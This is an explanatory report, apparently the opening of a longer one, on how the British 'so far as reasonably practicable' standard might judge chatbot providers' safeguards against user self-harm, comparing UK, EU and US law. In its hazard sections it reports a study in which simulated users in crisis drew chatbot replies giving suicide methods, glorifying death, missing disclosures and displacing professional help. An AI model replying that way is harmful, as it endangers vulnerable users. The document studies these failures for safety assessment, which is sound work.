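# What counts as reducing chatbot self-harm risk as far as reasonably practicable

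## The reasonably practicable test and the risk it would be applied to

For many kinds of risk, British safety law requires the people who create the risk to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". They must take every further precaution unless the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Mines, factories and nuclear sites have long worked under this standard. A newer risk is that a chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary language, contributes to a user's self-harm. Self-harm here means suicide, attempted suicide and self-injury without intent to die.

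Providers of consumer chatbots already fit safeguards, but some users will still come to harm, and someone then has to judge whether the provider did enough. At an English inquest that The Guardian (2026) reported in March, the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, had read a man's exchanges with OpenAI's ChatGPT. He noted that the program showed some concern about the man's questions but "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was worried about the effect of such software but felt unable to act because its reach was growing so fast. An assessor needs a standard for judging safeguards. The reasonably practicable test is a candidate with more than seventy years of case law behind it, but no statute clearly applies it to consumer chatbots, so for now it is a benchmark rather than a settled legal requirement.

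### The case of the unsupported roadway

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and no inspection would have found it. His widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner that had not done so was liable unless it proved that making them secure was not reasonably practicable.

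The Board argued that there had been no sign of the defect, and that if it had to prop this road it would have to prop every road in every mine. The trial judge agreed, but all three appeal judges disagreed. They accepted that cost could be a defence, but the Board had no evidence of the cost. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an advice organisation's note on the case, the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this road was reasonably practicable, even though more than half of the roads already had artificial support.

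Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, which the officials had not done. If there is a "gross disproportion" between them, so that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice, the owner has a defence. Asquith added that the owner must weigh them before the accident, so hindsight does not count.

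The judges differed over how much of the mine to consider. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died, which was some four hundred yards long and which the Board had already about half secured. Lord Justice Tucker would start from that part of the mine but also consider the owner's other obligations. He thought the Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, might have succeeded with evidence of a plan for securing all the roads in order of priority. Lord Justice Asquith found the evidence insufficient on either basis. A chatbot provider can likewise weigh a safeguard against the risk in one kind of conversation or across the whole service, and the answers may differ. Human review of every chat looks excessive, but human review of the few in which a user has disclosed a plan to self-harm may not.

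### How the weighing differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Most duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 carry the same qualification, and the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the older cases still shape how lawyers read it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, quotes Asquith's words as the definition in its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*. The statutes use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while engineers and risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

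In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure goes ahead if preventing the harm is worth more than the measure costs. Under the reasonably practicable test, it goes ahead unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the value of preventing the harm. The duty-holder, meaning the person or company the law requires to control the risk, has to show this gross disproportion. A measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth can therefore still be compulsory.

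HSE gives two extreme examples: spending £1m to save five members of staff from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. HSE offers no simple formula for the cases in between, but it says that the larger the risk, the more the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. Some guidance expresses this relation as a number called the disproportion factor.

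### Hazard, risk and what remains

HSE uses "hazard" to mean something that can cause harm, and "risk" to mean the likelihood and severity of that harm. Water on a staircase is a hazard, and the risk is the chance that somebody slips on it and how badly they would be hurt. Similarly, a chatbot's tendency to describe a method of suicide when asked is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people in danger ask, how often they get an answer, and what they would have done without one.

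Assessors have some choice in where they locate a hazard. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the fullest account of HSE's reasoning, gives the example of a flammable substance in a store. HSE prefers to start from the storage rather than the substance's chemistry, because the owner can do something about it, such as keeping less of the substance, replacing it with a safer one or storing it better. There is a similar case for naming a chatbot's hazards by what happens in its conversations. "Language models" is too broad a name to suggest a precaution, and the user's distress usually has causes that the provider does not control.

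Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) takes this definition from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute. The paper also cites Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. NIST deliberately leaves organisations, communities and regulators to decide how much risk is tolerable. Under the British test, a provider may stop reducing risk when the burden of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, as long as the remaining risk is not too high to tolerate.

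### The three bands

That last condition comes from a framework that HSE draws as a triangle with three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, comparable to risks people treat as trivial in daily life. The middle band holds the tolerable risks, which people put up with for some benefit, though "tolerable" does not mean that everyone would agree to them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, states that a risk in the middle band is tolerable only when it is ALARP.

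For the risk of death, HSE attaches yearly figures to the boundaries:

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death to an individual |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this level, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this level, for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below this level, for both | 1 in a million |

For risks to the public, the reasonably practicable test matters most between the last two figures. Below one in a million, HSE does not usually press for further action, although the duty to take any reasonably practicable measure still applies.

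HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", since public concern often settles the matter first. The figures are poorly suited to a product with a very large number of users. If a chatbot with 100 million users added an average risk of death of one in a million a year, about 100 people would die each year because of it. HSE accepts that a total can be unacceptable even where each person's average risk is low, and it makes a similar allowance for hazards that fall unfairly on the young or the vulnerable, so a provider could not rely on a low average alone. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of death from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is inside the bottom band. HSE still took firm enforcement action, in part because landlords who skipped safety checks were endangering their tenants, many of them young. The government also brought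 in licences for adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, despite a low historic death rate.

An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. HSE assesses the risk to several "hypothetical persons", each in a fixed relation to the hazard, with enough of them to cover every exposed group. Near a nuclear site, one might be a child who never leaves the closest house. For a chatbot, they could include a lonely teenager who talks to the same character every night, or an adult with passive suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of being dead without a stated plan or intent to act. Each person's added risk, the part that would not exist without the chatbot, would be the figure to compare with the bands. It is much harder to estimate than deaths from gas.

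### The order in which HSE decides

HSE's inspectors usually begin with good practice rather than numbers. HSE defines good practice as standards of risk control that it has recognised as satisfying the law in a given situation. In most cases, inspectors only need to compare what the duty-holder does with those standards. A duty-holder who prefers another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. Good practice is a minimum that applies whatever the estimated risk. For example, a machine needs its guard even if people use it only briefly.

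A new technology may have little or no good practice to follow. The duty-holder should then follow whatever exists and ask whether anything further would reduce the risk. The presumption is that the duty-holder will adopt any such measure, subject to a comparison of risk and sacrifice from "first principles". Judgement is often enough to tell that a cheap measure is required if it removes a good deal of risk, or that a very expensive one is not required if it removes hardly any. Formal cost-benefit analysis is used where the answer is unclear and the stakes are high, and even then HSE treats the result as one consideration among several.

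HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves its detailed ALARP papers for work where good practice is not yet established or where disaster is possible. Chatbots fit the first case fairly well. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) has already proposed applying the test to complex models in safety-critical industries. An auditor would check that the duty-holder has looked for the sources of model risk, scale the verification to the possible consequences and expect a written case that further reduction would be disproportionate. The paper observes that a model creates risk only when it informs someone's actions. In a plant, that person is usually a trained employee following a procedure, whereas a chatbot user may be in crisis, with nobody else there to question the output.

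Deaths can still occur when a duty-holder has met the test. HSE lists the belief that they cannot among its "fallacies about ALARP" and says that only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely, which it admits is an uncomfortable thought. A user's death therefore does not prove that the provider did too little. A provider with no known deaths could also have failed the test, because it may have overlooked something it should have considered. The Coal Board lost its case over a question its officials had never asked.

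### How a chatbot can add to the risk

The hazards fall into five groups. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on four of them. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, either thinking about suicide or explicitly planning it. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with six public products. Two were companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, which simulate a friend or partner, and four were general-purpose chatbots. A second model labelled the replies for nine harmful behaviours. Eight of these match a hazard in the table, but "shame and stigma induction" doesn't fit neatly into any row.

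| Hazard | What happens | Labels used by Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Replies contain facts that make self-harm easier or more lethal | Harmful methods and instructions |
| Encouragement or validation | Replies endorse hopelessness, romanticise death or move a plan forward | Validating harmful beliefs; glorification and normalisation; advancing toward harmful action |
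| Missed signals | Replies pass over a disclosure or play it down | Minimising or deflecting; denying user risk |
| Dependence | The user comes to rely on the chatbot compulsively | None |
| Displaced human help | The chatbot takes the place of friends, family or professional care | Substituting professional care; human connection displacement |

In HSE's terms, the experiment measures hazards. It shows how often dangerous replies appear once a simulated user is in crisis, but cannot show how often a real death would follow.

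The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites an analysis of 9,000 standardised responses in which commercial chatbots gave information that could make an attempt more lethal under some conditions. The review describes the risk as two-sided because other research found that chatbots also fail to direct people to crisis help. A provider can fix one of these faults without fixing the other.

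*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Nobody checked these recollections against the conversations. Liao and colleagues had transcripts, and when the simulated user was planning suicide, 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations (71%) contained glorification, a push toward action or harmful instructions. News stories and lawsuits allege similar behaviour in real cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* counted at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part, but such accounts cannot establish cause.

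Character.AI's personas fully recognised the danger in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about explicit plans, where recognition mattered more. Recognising the risk did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, recognised it in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more harmful flags. The two safest systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, averaged about two flags or fewer per conversation, against 12 to 17 for the companion apps, but each still had at least one flag in nearly half of its conversations. An OpenAI model judged the conversations, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

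Twenty turns are too few to show dependence. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift toward crisis over days or weeks, and lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can develop even when no reply is overtly unsafe. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of harms from AI companions, adds lasting isolation and a reduced capacity to change a bad situation. But the direction of causation is uncertain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. If people already in danger are the most likely to become dependent, an assessor who attributes all of their risk to the chatbot will overstate how much it added.

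Displaced help is the hardest of the five hazards to observe, because it consists of conversations that never took place. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can know whether she would have told one of them if ChatGPT had not existed. In the Singapore experiment, substitution for professional care rose more than any other behaviour in the companion apps as the simulated users moved from thoughts to plans, from 2.0 to 5.8 instances per conversation. However, only four of the six experts who reviewed the labels agreed with the researchers' definition of it. Reducing the other hazards can make this one worse. A chatbot that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide gives out no dangerous information, but it may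 leave a person who has told no one else without anyone to talk to.

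## Establish which legal standard applies to the provider

An assessor should establish which legal standard applies to the provider before judging any safeguard, because leaving a safeguard out may be lawful under one standard and a breach of another. Unlike the Coal Board, which knew which statute it had to satisfy, a chatbot provider in Britain faces several possible standards that demand different amounts of precaution. Most of them either don't cover consumer chatbots or may not apply to them.

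### Section 3 of the 1974 Act

The reasonably practicable test could apply directly to a chatbot through section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under that section, an employer must run its undertaking so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety.

The courts have read those words broadly. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at its plant, because the repair was part of the company's undertaking. Running a chatbot is the main business of some providers, so it should qualify more easily than the tank repair did. A prosecutor does not have to prove injury. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possible danger,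 in that case bacteria from a cooling system, was enough. The section can also cover suicide. In 2021 a court fined an NHS trust in Essex £1.5m after HSE prosecuted it under section 3 for failing to make its wards safe for suicidal patients, 11 of whom had died.

A provider's lawyers would point out that the trust had those patients in its care and controlled the building. They could also rely on section 1, which describes the Act's purpose as protecting the public from risks connected with the activities of "persons at work", since no employee takes part when a chatbot answers someone. The reply is that employees trained the model, chose its safeguards and decided to release it.

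Section 6 is a stronger objection to applying the Act to chatbot providers. It places duties on designers and suppliers, but apart from fairground equipment it mostly covers things for use at work, which suggests that Parliament left consumer products to other laws. The Act generally applies within Great Britain, but many providers build and run their models abroad. HSE also tends to leave section 3 cases to another regulator where more specific legislation exists.

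There is a reasonable argument, from its wording alone, that section 3 of the 1974 Act covers chatbot providers. The argument is stronger for decisions about design and release than for any single reply. The prosecution records still need to be checked for any attempt by HSE or a court to apply section 3 to a chatbot provider. The silence of other regulators doesn't settle whether it applies. In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that some chatbots "remain unregulated under the OSA", but they were referring to the Online Safety Act and didn't address the 1974 Act. Even if section 3 applies, it only supports a prosecution, because section 47 prevents a bereaved family from suing for a breach of it.

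### The Online Safety Act and the chatbots outside it

The Online Safety Act 2023, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, is the more obvious law to check. Woodhouse (2026) explains in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* that it covers search services and services where users share content with each other. Both kinds must protect everyone from illegal content. If children are likely to use them, they must also protect children from some lawful content, including material that encourages suicide or self-harm.

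These duties require only what is "proportionate". In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Murray (2026), summarised them as a duty to assess risks and put "proportionate systems and processes" in place. For illegal content, section 10 of the Online Safety Act names two factors in deciding what is proportionate: the findings of the provider's own risk assessment, and the provider's size and capacity. The section does not require a measure's cost to far exceed its benefit before a provider may leave it out. The second factor also helps small companies, whereas HSE disregards a duty-holder's ability to pay when it applies the reasonably practicable test. A start-up with a dangerous companion app could therefore argue under the Act that it cannot afford a safeguard.

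The Online Safety Act also treats good practice differently from the 1974 Act. A provider that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having complied with the duty they relate to. It doesn't have to look for further measures, whereas a duty-holder under the 1974 Act does, so the contents of the codes matter a great deal.

Several people who shaped the Act think the codes contain too little. At a House of Lords hearing in November, transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the former minister Sir Jeremy Wright said he had chosen a duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts because such a list goes out of date almost at once. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who had argued for that approach, said Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. If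 that pattern continued, a code for chatbots might cover illegal replies thoroughly but barely address hazards such as missed signals.

Many one-to-one chatbots are outside the Act altogether. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not regulate a chatbot that meets all three of these conditions:

- its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another;
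- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Act does not cover services that draw their replies only from the model and have no function for sharing content. A general-purpose assistant that searches the live web is therefore at least partly covered. So is an app where users publish characters for others to talk to, as Ofcom interpreted the Act in a 2024 open letter. A companion app with a fixed cast of characters and no web search is probably not covered.

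This boundary has little to do with the risk of self-harm. A companion chatbot can encourage a user's hopelessness without searching the web, and in the Singapore experiment by Liao and colleagues, companion apps produced far more harmful replies than the safest general-purpose systems. An assessor has to check each product's features, and check again when they change, because adding or removing web search could change which legal standard applies.

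### The new power over "AI services"

Parliament has given ministers a way to close the gap. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since the end of April, adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State amend that Act by regulations. The new section defines an "AI service" as any internet service that is wholly or partly capable of generating AI content, so a chatbot that neither searches nor shares anything could come within scope.

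The regulations could give providers of AI services the same duties on illegal content that social media and search companies already have, or similar ones. They could also extend Ofcom's powers to demand information, impose fines and write codes. Ministers may exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds. The regulations may cover services based abroad if they have links with the UK. The UK government explains that a service people in the UK can use has such links if there are reasonable grounds to believe its illegal AI content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that breaches of the Online Safety Act can cost a company up to 10% of its global revenue.

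None of this binds a provider yet. A briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), describes the Act as only laying the groundwork for regulating AI services. The government says it must first consult and gather evidence about which duties would work. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the regulations.

Section 249 requires the Secretary of State to lay a progress report before Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless draft regulations are laid first. In early December, neither the report nor a draft appeared to have been published. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in June, fulfils a separate duty under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, not the one in section 249. Murray's statement of 16 November announced changes to Ofcom's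 codes on child sexual abuse, grooming and terrorism, but did not mention regulations for AI services.

### Harmful conversations that break no law

Ministers may use the new power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. Stephenson Harwood argues that this leaves out dangerous but lawful content, such as material that encourages people to harm themselves or take their own lives.

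Intentionally encouraging suicide is a crime under the Suicide Act 1961, and intentionally encouraging serious self-harm has been a crime since 2024. Both offences depend on a person's intention. Under the Online Safety Act, the relevant state of mind for content from a bot is that of whoever may be assumed to control it. A provider that has instructed its model never to encourage suicide does not intend a reply that does so anyway. That reply might therefore not count as illegal content, even if any reader would call it encouragement. Ministers could fix this by using their power under section 216A to amend the provisions on bots, but the wording would need thought.

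The second purpose doesn't cover a person who asks a chatbot for help with their own suicide. Suicide stopped being a crime in England and Wales in 1961, so that person is not using the chatbot to commit an offence. The wording fits someone who uses a chatbot to write messages urging another person to end their life.

Regulations on illegal content could partly cover two of the five hazards set out earlier, dangerous information and encouragement. They would cover almost none of the other three, which are missed signals, dependence and displaced human help. For example, a companion app might tell a lonely man every evening that it has missed him, answer at any hour and gently agree when he says his friends do not understand him. If he had stopped seeing them after six months, the app's messages would still not be a crime, either individually or together.

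The requirement of illegality excludes the lonely man. The definition of harm does not, because it already includes psychological harm, though section 216A forbids ministers to amend it. The list of duties that ministers may extend also omits those protecting children from lawful content, so a chatbot brought in this way would not necessarily owe them. The government has separate powers to restrict children's access to online services, but those would not help an adult.

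Measures to keep illegal replies from users could still help some people whose conversations are entirely lawful. For example, a provider might install a risk classifier, a separate model that reads a conversation and flags signs of self-harm risk. It would also flag some lawful conversations, but the provider could choose what, if anything, to do for those users. Under the reasonably practicable test, the assessor would ask whether the conversation created a risk and what it would take to reduce it, whether or not the replies were legal.

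### Product law and the chatbot in a browser

A chatbot used in a browser may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although people who blame a chatbot for a death often call it a defective product. The Act makes producers liable, without proof of fault, for defective products, meaning those less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Someone using a chatbot in a browser doesn't receive a disk or a copy of the model. They send text to a program running on a computer elsewhere and get text back, which looks more like a service than like goods.

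A downloaded app is only slightly closer to counting as goods, because the model usually still runs on the provider's machines. English courts have been reluctant to treat software as goods when it is supplied without a physical medium. The Court of Appeal took that view in *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* (2018), a dispute about a sales agent's commission. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the same rules differently, but neither court was interpreting the 1987 Act, so the point remains arguable. A paying subscriber also has a contractual right under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 to digital content of satisfactory quality, which includes safety, but this is of limited use to the family of someone who used the free version.

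The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025, partly to consider whether the 1987 Act suits software and AI. Any change it recommends would bind a provider only after legislation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already names software as a product for its member states.

### "As far as possible" and the European alternative

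The EU's AI Act comes closer than British law to stating how far the provider of an AI system must go in reducing risk. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and control those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate.

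The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to most consumer chatbots, because the Act does not class general conversation as a high-risk use. They could cover a chatbot that counts as a medical device, or one used to make decisions about jobs or education. For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty is to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way likely to cause significant harm, which could apply in an extreme case. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

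When British ministers write duties for AI services, they will face the same choice that arose in drafting Article 9. The European Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this strict-sounding standard does not work. A provider could always add one more measure. Read literally, the standard would oblige a company to employ someone to read every conversation as it happens, because it could do so.

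Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw their evidence from the regulation of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, with a heavy weighting towards safety, much as ALARP does. The revised text ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a risk was as low as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suspect that "state of the art" means little more than what industry already does. A chatbot provider could satisfy such a rule by copying its largest competitor, even if that competitor had loosened its safeguards to keep up with a rival.

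They prefer a standard of reasonableness, under which the provider would openly weigh whether a measure is worth its cost, whether it undermines the system's usefulness, and whether the risk is large enough to justify the effort. Their example of the second consideration is a speed limit of 5 km per hour, which would save lives but defeat the purpose of driving. Refusing to discuss sadness would likewise defeat the purpose of a chatbot.

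The paper acknowledges a serious objection to weighing costs against lives. Doing so involves value judgements, and commercial providers have an interest in resolving every uncertainty in favour of spending less. The paper's first answer is that the law should give safety more weight than cost, and it suggests ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise because that standard already does this. Its second answer is that regulators and affected groups should help decide what counts as acceptable, rather than engineers alone. The first answer is easier to put into a statute. For self-harm, the affected groups would include people who have survived a suicide attempt and bereaved families, and a provider has little reason to consult them unless someone requires it to.

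The final Act took a middle course by replacing "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this phrase workable only if courts softened it by reading it alongside other references to reasonableness. The Parliament had also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final Act omits "reasonably". The Act can therefore still be read strictly, and a provider of a high-risk system cannot be sure how much weight cost carries.

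### American negligence and the Hand formula

Most of the best-known lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are American, and many of them allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The usual way to express that idea as a calculation comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). The owner is at fault for omitting the precaution if

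*B* < *P* × *L*

Since a safeguard rarely removes a risk completely, *P* is best understood as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. *P* × *L* is then the expected benefit of the precaution, and the formula requires the precaution whenever it is worth more than it costs. The reasonably practicable test uses the same quantities but multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, *k*, which is greater than one. The provider may leave the precaution out only if

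*B* > *k* × *P* × *L*

The Hand formula is in effect the same test with *k*, the disproportion factor, set to one. A hypothetical safeguard might cost £5m a year and reduce the expected loss from self-harm by £2m. Under the Hand formula, the provider may leave it out. If the disproportion factor is 3, the limit is £6m and the provider must adopt it. If the factor is 2, the limit is £4m and the provider may leave it out. The two standards differ only for measures that cost between one and *k* times the expected loss they prevent.

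Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that judges can rarely put precise figures on such outcomes and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion in either direction. English negligence law considers much the same factors: how likely and severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how they affect the activity's usefulness. In both countries, a claimant must also show that the provider owed the person a duty of care and that its failure caused the death, and a claim can fail on either point before the court considers safeguards.

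Plaintiffs can sue chatbot providers for negligence under existing law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided which precautions the company should have taken. Some governments have since written specific rules, including California's SB 243 and Australia's online safety codes.

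### The standards in order

The table is ordered from the strictest wording to the least strict. The order of the last two rows is debatable, because "proportionate" doesn't set a fixed ratio of cost to safety, and Ofcom could interpret it more or less strictly than a court would apply the Hand formula. UK product law doesn't fit the ranking because its test is how safe a product is, not how much effort its producer made.

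| Standard | When a provider may stop | Does it bind consumer chatbots today? |
|---|---|---|
| "As far as possible" (Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act) | When no further reduction is possible, whatever the cost | No. The final Act uses different words |
| "As far as technically feasible" (AI Act, Article 9) | When no further reduction is feasible, for risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate | Only those with a high-risk use, once the duties apply |
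| "So far as is reasonably practicable" (1974 Act, section 3) | When the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit | Unclear. There are arguments both ways |
| "Proportionate" measures (Online Safety Act) | When measures are proportionate to the assessed risk and the provider's size and capacity, or match Ofcom's codes | Those that search the web or let users share content. Others only if ministers make regulations |
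| Reasonable care (US negligence, on the Hand formula) | When going further would cost more than it is worth | Yes, where a court finds a duty of care |

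## Estimate how much risk the chatbot adds

Whichever standard applies, an assessor needs a rough estimate of the risk before judging how much a provider should spend on reducing it. That estimate depends on how many people at risk of self-harm use the chatbot and how much the chatbot changes their risk. Estimates of the number of at-risk users vary widely. The chatbot's effect on their risk is almost unknown, and the figures people quote for it often measure only how many at-risk users there are.

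### Who uses chatbots, and how many are in danger

Children in the UK are more likely than adults to use chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026) reports use by eight in ten children and two thirds of adults. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the exact shares as 81% and 64% over six months. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by the online safety educator Children of the Digital Age, adds that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, and that the 81% refers to children who use the internet. Telecompaper applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17, so an assessor who needs a figure for younger children should check Ofcom's own tables.

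Of the children who use chatbots, 35% do so daily, 53% use them for schoolwork and 9% use them for company or someone to talk to. The last group is about 7% of all the children surveyed who go online, but it isn't a count of children at risk. As Children of the Digital Age points out, a child can enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached, and a child who asks for advice may not think of it as company.

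The best-known estimate of users in danger comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this was 1.2 million of roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, that would be 1.35 million people, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

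The 0.15% includes only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, so it probably misses most people with passive suicidal ideation. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but a share of messages can't be converted into a number of people. The 1.2 million is also a weekly figure, whereas HSE's bands use yearly risks. The yearly total is somewhere between 1.2 million, if the same people appear every week, and about 62 million, if they are different people each week. Only the provider can find out the actual number.

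The definition of mental health use matters just as much. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. An identifiable person sought help for a psychological problem in 0.21% of them, while 4.90% contained some mental health content.

The detector behind both figures also made mistakes. When tested on 370 conversations that people had coded by hand, it flagged 87% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 95% of the others (its specificity), which means it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations that did not qualify. At that rate across the whole collection, false positives alone could produce a figure close to 4.90%. The hand-coded conversations may have been harder to classify than average, so the real error rate is probably smaller. Still, false positives can inflate any count of something rare, including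 OpenAI's.

Comparable figures from other providers are hard to find. Anthropic runs a risk classifier on conversations with Claude, but Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that it also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, so the number of flags would not equal the number of people in danger. OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Reuters, teenagers used ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and under 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures on time spent are useful for studying dependence but don't show how many of the teenagers were at risk.

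An assessor with access to a provider's records can make a better estimate than any of these. The provider can count people over a year, publish its definition, and estimate how many cases its detector missed by having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

### The danger that was there already

None of these figures shows that a chatbot made anyone suicidal. As OpenAI observes, distress exists in every society, so any service with enough users will have some who are in distress. Most of the 1.2 million would be at risk whether or not they used ChatGPT. The assessor needs the difference between two probabilities for the same person:

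*added risk* = *R*(with the chatbot) − *R*(without it)

The national suicide rate shows why the first term alone is no use. In England and Wales about 11 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, or 1.1 in 10,000, against HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. If a chatbot's users, or a supermarket's customers, were a cross-section of the population, their risk of suicide would be slightly over the limit even if the chatbot or supermarket had no effect on any of them.

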